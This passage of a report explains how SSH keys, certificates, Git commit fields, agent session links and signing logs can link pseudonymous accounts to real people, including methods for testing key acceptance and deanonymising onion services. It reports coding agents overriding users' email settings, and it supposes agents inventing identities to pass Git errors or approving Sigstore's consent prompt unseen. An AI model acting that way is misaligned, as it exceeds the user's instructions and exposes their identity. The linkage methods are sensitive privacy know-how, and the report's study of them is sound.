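Ayer's simpler proposal resembles Kaiser's. The server would not reveal whether it accepts a key until the client has sent a signature. The current protocol permits this, and users with one key would notice no difference. Users with several keys would have to tell their client which one to use for each server, or let it sign with each in turn, which could require entering a passphrase or pressing a button on a security device for every signature.

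Ayer says the server should verify the signature before it looks up the key. Otherwise, the time it took to reject a false signature could reveal whether the key was on the list. Verifying the signature first would also answer much of Miller's objection, at least for keys, because the server would never look up a key for someone who lacked the private key.

The change wouldn't stop servers from collecting clients' keys, and it could make the leak worse. Roy and colleagues note that a client that signs before checking whether the server accepts its key gives the server proof that a particular person tried to connect. If the client tries all its keys, the proof may cover keys for unrelated services.

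Patulea also tried a modified server that accepts every key at the query stage and rejects a wrong key only after receiving a signature. A client with one wrong key and one right key could still log in. Patulea called the test very superficial, and the published log doesn't show the acceptance that the server should have sent for the first key. In the same thread, the security researcher HD Moore suggested that the query could include a simple proof that the client holds the private key. Bern (2026), in *SSHamble pubkey-hunt defense?*, asked whether users would then have to approve a signature for every key they had loaded, and complained that servers already count each rejected key as a failed login.

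Closing both leaks takes more cryptography. Ayer describes a solution based on private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. It would need changes to the protocol and access to all of the user's private keys. It also uses SSH keys for encryption, but hardware devices such as the YubiKey don't support encryption with keys made for signing.

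Roy and colleagues built a system along these lines that works with existing keys of all the standard types. The server learns how many keys the client has and that it accepts at least one of them, but not which. The client learns only which of its own keys the server accepts and roughly how many keys are on the server's list. Neither side gets proof it could show to others.

The system is fast enough for everyday use. With ten elliptic-curve keys on each side, a login needed 9 kB of data and took 12.4 milliseconds. With RSA keys, an older type, it took 226 milliseconds. A bigger obstacle than speed is that both sides would have to install new software, and Ayer's objection about hardware keys seems to apply here too. None of the OpenSSH changes described above adopts this method or Ayer's simpler one.

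### When a coding agent makes the connection

The agent that set up Ines's download page used the key already on her laptop, so the new server accepts that key. Someone who suspects that greywren is Ines Talvik can copy the key from her work account and test whether the server would accept it. Suppose they have already matched the four traits from the earlier example and put the probability at 85%, or odds of 5.6 to 1. Without a canary, they can't rule out that the server responds positively to every key, but only about 1 server in 500 does. If nobody planted the key, a positive response raises the odds to roughly 2,800 to 1, or more than 99.9%.

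Ines would at least have known that the server was meant to be separate. Nothing in the result would alert her or the agent, because the login succeeds and Ines's screen doesn't show how the server responds to strangers.

Coding agents also weaken the assumption that reassured Ayer about the first leak. He thought he was unlikely to be tricked into connecting to a malicious SSH server, since people don't follow SSH links as casually as they open web pages. But Git can download code over SSH, and Golubin noted that an attacker could collect someone's keys by getting them to copy a project from a private Git server. An agent may do that because a project's setup instructions tell it to. If ssh-agent holds all of the user's keys, the server can see them all before the download fails. No study has measured how often coding agents do this, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

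Loading every key can also cause problems on legitimate services. Everyone who connects to GitHub over SSH uses the same username, git, and Valsorda explains that GitHub identifies them by their key. If the laptop offers Ines's work key first, GitHub will treat the agent as her work account even when it is trying to update greywren's project. The update will fail if that account has no access. If the agent then gave the work account access, it would create a link between that account and greywren on GitHub itself.

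The tools for installing keys can add to the exposure. In a message quoted by hvjunk (2025) in *(PerSource)Penalties default perhaps too aggressive?*, Miller says that ssh-copy-id, the usual tool, tries to connect with each key to find out which are already installed. The text form of a public key also has room for a comment, which OpenSSH's key generator fills by default with the user's login name and the computer's name. GitHub omits the comment when it publishes a key, but an agent that copies the whole line to a server copies the comment too, and anyone who can read the file there may find "ines" next to the key.

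Using a separate key for greywren's server prevents the match with the work account only if the laptop never offers that key elsewhere. Ayer warns that a hostile server could save the keys it sees and then search for other servers that accept them. OpenSSH 10.5 has an option that prints the keys the client will try, in order, so an agent can check them before it connects. Much older settings can restrict this list, but someone has to configure them for each server.

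If Ines discovers the problem, she can do more about it than about a published commit. Once she installs a new key and removes the old one from authorized_keys, the server will reject the old one no matter who tests it. Removing the old public key only from her work account would help much less, because anyone who had saved a copy could still test the server with it. Neither step affects someone who has already run the test and recorded the result.

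## How often keys are reused across accounts, servers and certificates

An outsider can connect greywren's server to Ines only because the same key is in two places. Several research groups have measured how often keys are reused, but their percentages are hard to compare because some count surplus copies of a key and others count the accounts or addresses that share one. If ten servers share keys in pairs, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 100%.

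### Client keys on more than one site

The largest published study of client keys is by Somorovsky and colleagues, who downloaded the public keys of users on GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad (a hosting site run by Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux) in June 2023 and again in January 2025. Their total of 31.6 million keys is the sum of the distinct keys in each scan, so a key present both times is counted twice.

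They organised the data in a way that would show which accounts share a key, but they published no rate of reuse. Their totals do allow a rough calculation:

| | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 9,200,005 | 10,504,094 |
| GitLab | 5,784,689 | 6,957,289 |
| Launchpad | 143,374 | 151,264 |
| Sum of the three sites | 15,128,068 | 17,612,647 |
| Distinct keys across all three | 14,562,384 | 17,059,954 |
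| Difference (calculated) | 565,684 | 552,693 |

In January 2025, between about 401,000 and 553,000 keys, or 2.4% to 3.2% of the distinct keys, were on more than one site, assuming each site's total counts a key only once. Adding the three totals counts a key on two sites one extra time and a key on all three two extra times, so the sum exceeds the number of distinct keys by about 553,000. The upper estimate applies if no key is on all three sites, and the lower applies if all 151,264 of Launchpad's keys are.

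That percentage probably understates how often people with accounts on two sites use the same key for both, because it includes everyone who uses only one site. It also leaves out Bitbucket, which doesn't let strangers download its users' keys. But if a site's total counts a key once for each account that has it, some of the difference is reuse within a single site. The totals also don't show whether two accounts with the same key belong to one person, or whether that person would mind if others knew.

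The difference fell from 3.9% to 3.2% of distinct keys between the two scans. It fell for both main key types, so the retirement of old RSA keys can't fully explain the drop. People may have become more careful, or newer users may be less likely to have accounts on several sites.

Somorovsky and colleagues withheld the raw data, which include usernames and account creation dates, because the data could enable "account linking and activity tracking" across the three sites. They did release their collection software, arguing that repeating the work takes enough effort to prevent casual attacks. This may be optimistic, because Valsorda collected GitHub's keys in less than a couple of weeks. They also argue, more convincingly, that the sites can still decide to hide their users' keys as long as nobody publishes a full copy.

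Lenski (2025), in *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, did compare usernames. Lenski, who works for SandboxAQ, a company that sells software for tracking cryptographic keys, gathered about 5 million user keys from GitHub, GitLab and other sites that offer the same interface as GitLab. Tens of thousands of the keys were on more than one site. A partial collection reveals a match only if it contains both copies, which could explain why this count seems low next to the figures above. A random sample of 28% of each site's keys would contain about 8% of the matches, or roughly 45,000.

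Most of the matching accounts had the same or similar usernames, and their owners weren't trying to hide anything. In a few cases the usernames were completely different, and Lenski thought those users might be alarmed to learn that anyone could link their accounts. Ines would be in this group if she had used her work key for a greywren account on another site.

Lenski also found about 200 keys that served both as a user's key on a code-hosting site and as a server's host key. Anyone who connects to such a server receives the key and can look up the operator's account without testing a list of candidates. Lenski suspects that these users uploaded the wrong file when the site asked for a public key. An agent working on a new server could easily make the same mistake, since the host keys may be the only keys it can find there.

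### The same key on two GitHub accounts

In *10% of TLS Certificates Reuse Private Keys*, a blog post for the company Truffle Security, Ayrey and Leon (2024) reviewed the keys of 65 million active GitHub accounts and reported that 2% of the accounts shared a key with another account. They say developers often use the same key for a personal account and a corporate one.

Valsorda says that nobody can use one SSH key for two GitHub accounts, because GitHub identifies users by their keys. GitHub's help page for the "Key already in use" error confirms that GitHub refuses a key already on another account or repository.

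Ayrey and Leon add that GitHub started blocking this kind of reuse in autumn 2024, after their research. That would resolve the conflict, but the rule seems to be much older. GitHub's *Error* describes the same refusal in an edition for release 2.15 of Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub discontinued that release in October 2019.

*I've Got 1.2 Million Keys*, an undated post by the consulting firm RSM, reports that 398 of 1,191,694 keys from GitHub, or about 1 in 3,000, were shared between accounts. RSM says the accounts had probably changed their names, or that one person had separate accounts for work and private use.

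The table above provides another check. If 2% of 65 million accounts shared a key, those 1.3 million accounts would hold at least 650,000 surplus copies. The difference for June 2023, more than a year before the supposed change, is only 565,684, and that includes reuse between sites. The 2% figure therefore can't be right if the site totals count a key once per account, but the table can't be used to test it if they count a key once per site. Ayrey and Leon don't explain how they counted, so their figure is best left aside.

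GitHub's rule gives Ines some protection, but an agent could easily undo it. Suppose the agent tries to add her work key to greywren's GitHub account and gets the error. On its help page, GitHub mainly advises removing the key from the other account and then adding it to this one. If the agent does that, the key moves from Talvik's account to greywren's, and anyone who saved the earlier list can connect the two accounts. GitHub suggests making a new key pair only if the old one can't be transferred, but for Ines that would be the right choice from the start.

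Nothing prevents the same key from being used on different sites. Bitbucket also requires keys to be unique, according to Atlassian's *"Must be unique" or "already registered" error*, but it checks for duplicates only among its own accounts and projects.

### Host keys at several addresses

A server sends its host key to anyone who connects, before any login, so researchers can collect host keys by scanning the internet. The server's software usually creates the key during setup, and administrators have a good reason not to change it, because everyone who has connected before would then get a warning about a possible attack. When two addresses have the same host key, they may lead to the same machine, or to two machines, one of which is a copy of the other.

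In *Active and Passive Collection of SSH key material for cyber threat intelligence* (2021), Dulaunoy, Huynen and Thirion of CIRCL, a computer security response team in Luxembourg, describe Passive SSH, a database built on this principle. A scanner connects to each server, reads its opening messages and stores its address, software version, supported algorithms and host-key fingerprints. An investigator who finds a malicious server can look up its host key and see which other addresses have presented it and when, without contacting any of them.

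CIRCL's copy covered 10.3 million IPv4 addresses. Only incident response teams and vetted researchers can use it, but the software is open source, so anyone could build a similar database. The software keeps old records, so changing a host key doesn't erase links it has already stored. Dulaunoy and colleagues note that SSH keys also change less often than the keys in web certificates, which lets investigators follow a server for longer.

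Network researchers use SSH host keys to work out which addresses belong to the same device, a task called alias resolution. *Pushing Alias Resolution to the Limit* (Albakour, Gasser and Smaragdakis, 2023) grouped addresses that presented the same host key, software version and list of algorithms. SSH servers answered the scan at 15.9 million IPv4 addresses, and about 3.2 million of those (one in five) shared all three with at least one other address. More than 60% of the SSH groups contained only two addresses.

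Albakour and colleagues also found 634,000 groups that contained both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. IPv6, the newer system, has far too many addresses to scan them all, so they worked from a list of addresses likely to be active. If a server's IPv6 address is on such a list, someone who knows only its IPv4 address can find the IPv6 one.

Albakour and colleagues compared their SSH groups with the results of three other methods and found 96% or 97% agreement. However, each comparison covers only devices that both methods can handle. One method relies on counters in the packets that devices send, and could verify only 13% of the 61,000 sampled groups. The other two work on devices that answer routing or network-management requests, which many rented servers don't. The agreement may therefore be lower for servers like greywren's.

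Nezhadian, Branca and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Characterizing Propagation of Reuse RSA Certificates and Keys across PKI Ecosystem* that around 29% of the 13.7 million RSA host keys they collected in 2021 were duplicates. They conclude that reuse has probably decreased, because a study from 2011–12 led by Nadia Heninger found that 65% of SSH hosts shared a key with another host.

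Reuse may well have fallen, but this comparison is weak evidence of that because the 29% counts surplus copies while the 65% counts hosts. The newer figure may also include many repeats from the same machine. Nezhadian and colleagues tried six ports (numbered entry points for network services) at each address and obtained 13.7 million keys from 10.4 million addresses. If the 3.2 million keys beyond one per address were all repeats, they would make up more than four-fifths of the 3.9 million duplicates.

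Stephen Farrell, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, scanned mail servers in ten countries to find out why servers share keys, and recorded the keys they used for mail, web and SSH connections (*Clusters of Re-Used Keys*, 2018). In Ireland, a randomly chosen mail server had at least a 53% chance of sharing a key with another Irish address. Some of the sharing was innocuous, since one hosting company gave single machines up to about 20 addresses. In another case, 1,991 addresses shared keys because they served about 250 customers of the same marketing tool. A match between two of those customers shows only that they have a supplier in common.

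### What certificates and public logs reveal

Websites prove their identity with TLS certificates. In a certificate, a company or non-profit called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to one or more hostnames. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public Certificate Transparency logs, so that domain owners can find certificates that someone else has obtained for their domains.

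Anyone can search the certificate logs for links between hostnames. One certificate may list several hostnames. For example, the certificate for greywren's download page also listed the family photograph site. Separate certificates may also contain the same public key, which links their hostnames even though no single certificate lists them all.

The logs can also expose a hostname its owner has never shared. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) collected the names on all certificates issued over 26 days and added a list of a million popular domains, for a total of about 515 million names. If an agent requests a certificate for a private test site called something like "talvik-backup", that name becomes public too, even if nobody visits the site.

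Neef and Wisiol found that about 1 in 10,000 of these domains published their servers' SSH host-key fingerprints in DNS, the internet's directory of names. These entries let users check a server's identity the first time they connect. But they also tie the hostname to a key, which an observer can compare with other keys even if a firewall blocks access to the server.

Ayrey and Leon report that 10% of 7 billion TLS certificates reuse a private key. This is a vendor's own count, and much of the reuse may reveal nothing new, because many sites keep the same key when they renew a certificate. Ayrey and Leon cite acme.sh, a program that obtains certificates automatically, as one tool that reuses the key unless the user asks for a new one. They also warn that certificate logs often contain both a preliminary and a final version of the same certificate, but they don't say whether they removed these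 duplicates before calculating the 10%.

Some of the examples do connect different names. Verizon used one private key for more than 11 years across 113 domains. An unnamed software company had used a single key for many of its clients since 2014. When somebody compromised that key, the company revoked six clients' certificates and missed twelve, then obtained seven more with the same key. An individual who relies on default settings is unlikely to keep better track of keys than this company did.

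A free tool from Truffle Security makes it easy to find every logged certificate with the same key as a given certificate. GitGuardian, another security company, worked with Google to search the logs in bulk. Its *Certificates Exposed* describes how they matched private keys leaked on GitHub and Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, to the certificates that relied on them.

### Finding the servers behind onion services

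Some people hide a server much more carefully than Ines does, by running it as an onion service. An onion service is a website or other service that people reach through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that the two ends of a connection don't learn each other's addresses. But Tor hides only the route to the server. If the server sends a certificate or host key that it also uses on the public internet, a visitor can compare it with the public one.

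CARONTE, a tool from 2015, exploited this kind of mistake. According to the survey *De-anonymisation attacks on Tor* (2020), it collected an onion service's pages and certificates through Tor and searched them for clues to a public address, such as a domain name, a distinctive string or a certificate. Finally, it visited each candidate directly to check whether its content and certificates matched those of the onion service, since a shared string or certificate could be a coincidence. None of these steps depended on a flaw in Tor itself.

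Dulaunoy and colleagues looked for SSH host keys shared between onion services and public IP addresses. They scanned 8,194 active onion addresses and found 92 with an SSH service. Nine of those, about 10%, used a host key that the Passive SSH database had also recorded at a public IP address. The nine make up only 0.1% of all the onion addresses scanned. They note that many operators use a separate onion address for each service, which keeps SSH off the website's address, and that others block direct SSH access from the internet.

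The nine matches also don't necessarily mean that nine operators lost their anonymity, because some organisations openly run an onion address alongside their ordinary website. Dulaunoy and colleagues don't report whether these operators wanted to stay hidden, or whether any of the keys came from an image that many unrelated people use.

### Keys that come with an image or a device

Copied images and factory settings are the main source of false links between servers. Farrell found one of his own machines in a cluster he was studying. It had the same SSH host key as 20 other machines across three countries. He had started renting it in 2013, but the key file dated from 2012, so he concluded that the key had probably been in the hosting company's image. An observer who relied on the matching key would have wrongly attributed the other 20 servers to Farrell.

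Other companies have made the same mistake. runZero's *How to detect SSH key reuse*, an audit by a seller of network-scanning software, reports more than 350 cases of unrelated environments sharing a host key, and thousands more shared keys on the wider internet. NVD's *CVE-2025-30095* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes identical host keys in different installations of VyOS, an operating system for routers. The keys were for Dropbear, a small SSH server. The tool that builds VyOS prevents this for OpenSSH but not for Dropbear, so other Debian-based systems built with it could have the same flaw.

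Physical devices have caused false links on a larger scale. In 2015 the security firm SEC Consult analysed the built-in software of more than 4,000 devices from over 70 manufacturers and found 580 keys in active use on the internet. *4.1 million web hosts are exposing HTTPS and SSH traffic* (Gheorghe, 2015) reports that those keys affected about 9% of HTTPS hosts and more than 6% of SSH hosts. Such devices stay in service for a long time. Nezhadian and colleagues traced 950 certificates to 48,794 addresses with old equipment, an average of 51 addresses per certificate. Some of the certificates were valid for up to 50 years, and the researchers believe they were factory defaults.

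Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, are a newer source of reused keys. Developers often publish these images for others to use. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) reports 52,107 private keys in public images, and 275,269 TLS and SSH hosts that used leaked keys to prove their identity. The security risk is worse than the false links that reused keys create, because anyone who downloads one of these images gets the private key in it and can impersonate the servers that use that key.

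An image key can still be good evidence if only one person uses the image. Suppose Ines saves an image of her server and her agent starts every new machine from it, for work and for greywren. Unless someone replaces the host key, all the machines will present the same one, and an observer who concludes that they have a common owner will be right. A scan can show how widely a key has spread, but not who made the image.

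### Keys from faulty generators

The best-known key generator that gave strangers the same key was Debian's. From 2006 to 2008, Debian's version of the encryption library OpenSSL used so little randomness that keys varied mainly with the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program. Researchers have since worked out the possible keys, and Lenski compared the survey's data with a list of 791,515 of them. Anyone can look up the matching private keys, so even a successful login with one of these keys doesn't show who the user is.

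Few of Debian's weak keys remain in use. Lenski found them on 5 user accounts, 12 SSH servers and 14 TLS servers. On two of the SSH servers, the RSA and DSA keys came from consecutive process IDs. Somorovsky and colleagues found about 113 weak Debian RSA keys among the 17 million client keys from January 2025. They also found 35 weak DSA keys across both scans, and no two users shared one. In their tests, all three sites still accepted a new weak Debian RSA key.

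Similar faults have appeared since. In 2021, GitHub revoked keys made by three versions of GitKraken, a popular program for working with Git, because one of its components generated weak keys (GitHub, 2021). Nezhadian and colleagues say that the program created duplicate keys. GitHub also revoked keys that might have come from other programs with the same component, but warned that it couldn't identify every weak key. Still, the surveys suggest that matching client keys on the large hosting sites are now far more likely to come from deliberate reuse than from a bad generator.

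### What the counts leave out

The figures for client keys come mostly from code-hosting sites, which publish their users' keys. They don't measure how many servers accept a typical developer's key. The Catch-22 scan comes closest to measuring that, but it looked only for 52 keys that belonged to intruders. A similar search for ordinary people's keys would reveal the private servers of everyone in the sample, so researchers would probably need their consent.

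None of the studies estimates how often people reuse a key across identities they want to keep apart. The closest evidence is Lenski's few accounts with very different usernames, but many people choose different names on different sites without meaning to hide anything. There is also no good estimate of how often two servers with the same host key share an owner. Farrell could explain some of his clusters only by asking the people who ran the machines.

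None of the researchers recorded whether a person or a coding agent had set up an account or server. The most recent large collection of client keys dates from January 2025, before agents were common, so the existing reuse rates may not apply to agents' work. Agents could raise or lower reuse. People tend to skip the small chore of making a new key for each server, but an agent told to do it could do it every time. Without such instructions, an agent may use whichever key is already on the machine, as Ines's agent did.

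Agents that run in a cloud service can also share keys through copied images. If the provider starts every customer's session from an image that contains a key, servers that accept that key will seem to have a common owner when they don't. If each customer instead has a saved environment with its own key, and the agent uses that key for every project, the key will correctly link all of that customer's servers. Providers can most easily find out which happens, because they can count the keys in their customers' environments without scanning anyone's servers.

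## Identity data in commits, packages and container images

Matching keys requires an observer to collect them or query servers. Identity data in Git commits is easier to get, because each commit stores names and email addresses as plain text and everyone who downloads the project gets a copy. Packages, compiled programs and container images can contain similar data in places their makers rarely check.

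### The fields of one commit

This is the commit in which the agent published greywren's new release:

| Field | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Author name | greywren | A setting Ines made for this project |
| Author email | ines@talvik.example | The laptop's default settings |
| Author time | 14 September 2026, 21:47:10, UTC+3 | The laptop's clock and time zone |
| Committer name and email | greywren, ines@talvik.example | The same two settings |
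| Committer time | 14 September 2026, 21:52:31, UTC+3 | The clock again, after the agent corrected the message |
| Signature | None | Ines hasn't told Git to sign commits |
| Trailers | A line crediting the agent as co-author, and the address of the work session | The agent |

The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever made the commit. They are usually the same person, but they differ when someone applies a colleague's change or rebases old commits (rebuilds them on top of newer ones). Rebasing keeps the author and replaces the committer. If the agent rebased greywren's older commits on a machine with Talvik's details as the default, it would write those details into each commit's committer field. Git's history command normally shows only the author, so Ines could look through the history and miss Talvik's details.

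Git looks for an email address in several places. According to its documentation, an environment variable (a value that one program passes to the programs it starts) overrides everything in Git's settings files. Within the settings, a project's value overrides the user's general default, and a value typed into the command overrides both. If Git finds no address, it may build one from the login name and the computer's name. Someone who leaves the address blank for privacy can therefore unintentionally publish an address like "ines@talvik-laptop". Git has an option that turns off this guessing.

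Like Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI normally commits under the user's own Git identity, according to *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026). Tietze used environment variables to make it commit as "Codex" instead, in order to see which commits the agent had made. The same variables could keep a personal email address out of commits, but they could also put one in, because they override even a carefully chosen project setting.

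Git stores each timestamp in a commit as seconds since 1970 plus the local offset from UTC, which changes with daylight saving. Estonia and Turkey are both at UTC+3 in September, but Estonia moves to UTC+2 in winter and Turkey doesn't, so one January commit is enough to tell them apart. A cloud agent's machine is usually set to UTC, which hides the user's time zone in the commits it makes. But if greywren's history mixes UTC+3 with UTC, an observer can also guess which commits came from the cloud.

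### Why a pushed commit is hard to recall

Until Ines pushes a commit (uploads it to a shared copy of the project), she can correct it without anyone noticing. GitHub's *Private emails, now more private* (2017) warned users that pushing to a public repository publishes the authorship metadata along with the code. Once that metadata has been pushed, Git's design makes it hard to remove.

Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, which include the identifier of the previous commit:

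IDₖ = H(filesₖ, IDₖ₋₁, authorₖ, committerₖ, messageₖ)

Changing one character of an email address in a commit changes that commit's identifier, which in turn changes the identifier of every commit after it. If a project has 400 commits and the address first appears in the 150th, removing it replaces 251 commits. Anyone who has based work on the old commits then has to move it to the new history. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, advises consulting the project's owners before rewriting pushed commits, because the change affects every copy and open branch that contains them.

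Large projects often leave commits with the wrong identity uncorrected. A contributor to the text editor Emacs set up a new machine and pushed a commit under the name "Your Name" with a placeholder address, which compromised nobody's privacy. In *Git snafu* (2023), a discussion on the project's mailing list, the contributor asked whether the mistake could be fixed. One reply proposed an automatic check that would block such commits in future but wouldn't correct this one.

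Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the email address it is meant to hide. Someone with a copy of greywren's old history can compare it with the new one, and if 251 commits have new identifiers but identical files, the only difference is the email address. Archives such as Software Heritage, a non-profit that copies public source code, make such a copy more likely to exist.

### When the vendor's account supplies the address

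Ines could have prevented the leak in her commit with one project setting. Some agents don't use that setting, because their vendors take the user's identity from an account instead.

The maker of the code editor Cursor also runs coding agents in the cloud. A user named Hexcles reported in *Cloud Agent injects the wrong email in the Co-authored-by git hook* that the cloud agent credited them under their personal email address when it opened a pull request (a proposed change) in their employer's project. Hexcles had signed up to Cursor with a work address and had added that address to their GitHub account, but the account's primary address was personal. Cursor confirmed in a reply that the agent always uses the GitHub account's primary address, and the only workaround it could offer was to change that address.

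*Background Agents*, another report on Cursor's forum, is closer to Ines's situation. In late 2025, a user who wanted to keep two GitHub accounts separate had set Git and Cursor's GitHub connection to the second account, but had signed in to Cursor with the first. A background agent then opened a pull request for the second account with commits that named the first. The user described the result as "linking my two accounts which is not what I want". Connecting the accounts required no key matching or statistical inference, because both appeared in the same pull request.

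The cause seems to be the design of the cloud service. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a 2026 thread, Cursor's staff explained that cloud agents run on the company's servers, always commit as "Cursor Agent" and add the user as co-author. The editor's attribution switch affects only agents that run on the user's machine. The company had no switch for cloud agents and couldn't say when it would add one. A user who has configured their laptop correctly can therefore still publish the wrong name, because the cloud agent commits from a different computer, using different records.

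In another case, Claude Code itself apparently chose the address. According to Aident AI, a public bug report of 25 July 2026 found that version 2.1.220 put the signed-in account's email address into the model's context, the text the model works from. The reporter had set up a no-reply address, which GitHub provides so that people needn't publish their own. Claude Code overrode that setting by writing the account address into its Git commands, and used it for ten commits on the reporter's machine.

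This account is second-hand and rests mainly on one person's observations. Aident AI says that several people on Reddit described similar behaviour, but that their comments don't establish how common it is. When Aident AI wrote the guide, the bug report was still open and Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether it meant the agent to use the address this way. The mechanism is still plausible, because a value typed into a Git command overrides a project's settings. A separate address for greywren would not have protected Ines from an agent that behaved like this.

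On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a related safeguard that made Claude Code ask before a web request or shell command sent the account's email address over the network. Six days later it narrowed the check to refuse only shell commands that contain the address and also name a User-Agent, the label that identifies a program to a website. Making a commit sends nothing over the network, and an ordinary Git command doesn't normally name a User-Agent, so neither version would be expected to catch the July behaviour. Anthropic may have fixed that behaviour separately. Its changelog for the period doesn't mention a fix for commits, but it also omits many small fixes.

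### Lines that credit the agent

A line that credits only the agent reveals much less. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default adds a co-author line with the model's name and an Anthropic no-reply address that is the same for every user. If two commits share that address, both developers used Claude Code, as a great many people do. The model's name narrows the group slightly. Both details are quasi-identifiers, and they add at most a few bits of information to what an observer already knows.

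Commit lines that credit an AI assistant can also be wrong. In March 2026, Microsoft added an option to its code editor, VS Code, to credit its Copilot assistant in commits. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* describes how Microsoft turned the option on by default on 16 April without a release note. Developers then found the credit in commits they had written themselves, even with the editor's AI features disabled. VS Code added the line after they had finished editing the commit message, so they had no chance to remove it. Microsoft apologised and reversed the change in version 1.119, though TechRadar reported that developers were still unhappy that the bug had been released.

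The line stayed in the histories that had already received it. A project at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, opened an issue, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, just to remove the line from one commit. A false Copilot credit from those weeks could still help with linkage, because it suggests that the author used a recent version of VS Code and hadn't changed the default. It isn't reliable evidence about Copilot.

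Detecting which agent wrote a piece of code is a separate problem that doesn't depend on these lines. A co-author line with Ines Talvik's name and address identifies her, while one with Claude's shows only that she uses Claude Code.

### What a session link reveals

Since March 2026, every commit by GitHub's Copilot agent has included a link to the agent's session logs. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, cloud agent sessions are shared by default and listed for anyone with access to the repository. The logs show the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, and people who can view a shared session can read its prompts, responses and file changes. Users can archive a cloud session but can't delete it.

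On a public project, "anyone with access" could mean everyone, although GitHub doesn't specify whether visitors have to sign in. A developer who writes prompts as if to a private assistant could be publishing them. If Ines had told Copilot to finish before she left for the allotment, or to copy the layout from her employer's website, those remarks would appear in the session but not in the finished code.

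According to dsebastien's personal notes on Claude Code, people on the individual Pro and Max plans can make a session private or public, and any logged-in claude.ai user can view a public one. Team and Enterprise users can keep a session private or make it visible to their organisation. Individual users can also hide their display name and require viewers to have access to the code. Anthropic lets users permanently delete a cloud session and its data.

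OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is more permissive once a user decides to share. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, anyone with the link can view a shared session without an account. The link works until the user withdraws it, and the service then removes the data within 24 hours. The documentation sensibly advises people to treat these links like passwords, since the link alone grants access.

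A session link can connect commits even if nobody else can open it. The link contains a session identifier, and the agent puts the same one in every commit it makes during that session, which is how the link in greywren's release also ended up in a project under Ines's real name. An observer can match the two commits just by comparing their text. Making the session private or deleting it doesn't prevent this, because the link's text remains in both commits.

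A match can have an innocent explanation. People copy whole projects on GitHub, and the copies keep the original commit messages, including any session links. Someone could also paste another person's session link into a commit to mislead. But if different changes in two unrelated projects carry the same link, that is hard to explain unless the same session produced both. Starting a new session for each identity would have avoided this trace with almost no effort.

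### Forged names and signatures that prove real ones

Git accepts any author name or email address that a user types. GitHub links a commit to whichever account has registered the author's email address and shows that account's name and picture beside it, which can make a forged commit more convincing. A forger who knows Ines's address can make a commit that GitHub shows as hers without access to her account. A co-author line is even easier to forge because it is only text in the commit message.

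How much this weakens the evidence depends on who could have put the commit there. In greywren's case, somebody with permission to update the project published the address, so a stranger could not simply have planted it. Either greywren is Ines, or greywren used someone else's address. Suppose 1 in 20 pseudonymous developers eventually leaks their own address and 1 in 1,000 deliberately uses a real stranger's. The odds are then 50 to 1 that the address is greywren's own. The odds would be far lower for a commit in a project that anybody can copy and republish.

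An agent could also create a false link by accident. Git refuses to commit if it can't work out an identity, and an agent may make up a name and email address to get past the error. If the address belongs to somebody, the commit is attributed to that person.

Developers can guard against forgery by signing their commits. Git accepts OpenPGP keys, which people also use for encrypted email, and, since 2021, SSH keys. An OpenPGP signature normally identifies the key by its fingerprint, and the public key usually contains the owner's name and email address. An SSH signature includes the whole public key.

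That makes signing risky for a pseudonymous developer who has only one key. Suppose Ines had set Git to sign all her commits with the SSH key on her laptop, as an employer might require. The agent would inherit the setting and sign greywren's release with the same key. Everyone who downloads the program would have her public key and could look for it among the keys of known accounts, without first suspecting her.

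Signing her commits would also make it hard for a developer to deny that they are hers. Anyone can put her email address in a commit, but only someone with her private key can produce her signature. This protects her from forgery, but it also gives an observer nearly conclusive evidence that she made the signed commits.

When people edit files on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the resulting commits with its own key, so a match on that key is almost no help in identifying a person. GitHub's documentation says the Copilot agent's commits are also signed and labeled "Verified". The signature covers the commit message, so changing the co-author line would invalidate the signature. The co-author line in such a commit is therefore much better evidence of who assigned the task than one that someone could have typed by hand.

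### A permanent log of who signed what

Sigstore, a free service that many open-source projects use to sign software, lets developers sign without keeping a long-term key. The developer logs in with an account such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a newly made key to the account's email address. The developer signs the software with that key and throws the key away. A public log records the signature and the certificate so that users can later check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

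Every signature has a new key, but an observer can still link two releases by the email address, which is readable in the certificate. If the agent signed greywren's release while Ines was logged in to her personal account, the log would tie the release to her address. When an automated workflow signs the release, the certificate normally names the workflow and its repository instead of a person's address. This is safer for Ines only if the repository belongs to greywren.

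The log is permanent by design, because if Ines could quietly remove her address, an attacker could also remove the record of a malicious release. The log is a Merkle tree: the system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, represents the whole log. Anyone can confirm that an entry is in a log of *n* entries with about log₂ *n* hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. Changing or removing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can prove that the log was tampered with.

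Sigstore's signing program warns users before it publishes their email address and asks them to agree, which is a reasonable safeguard for a person who reads the warning. An agent told to finish the release may answer yes, as it does to other prompts, and the user may never see the question.

### Package fields and compiled programs

Most package formats have a field for the author's name and email address, and some tools fill it in automatically. Poetry, which manages Python projects, takes the author from Git's settings when it creates a project, so a mistake in those settings ends up in the package as well as the commits. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, separately attaches the publishing account's username and email address to each package. If Ines's agent published greywren's package from an npm account registered to her personal address, that address would still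 appear with the package after the author field was corrected.

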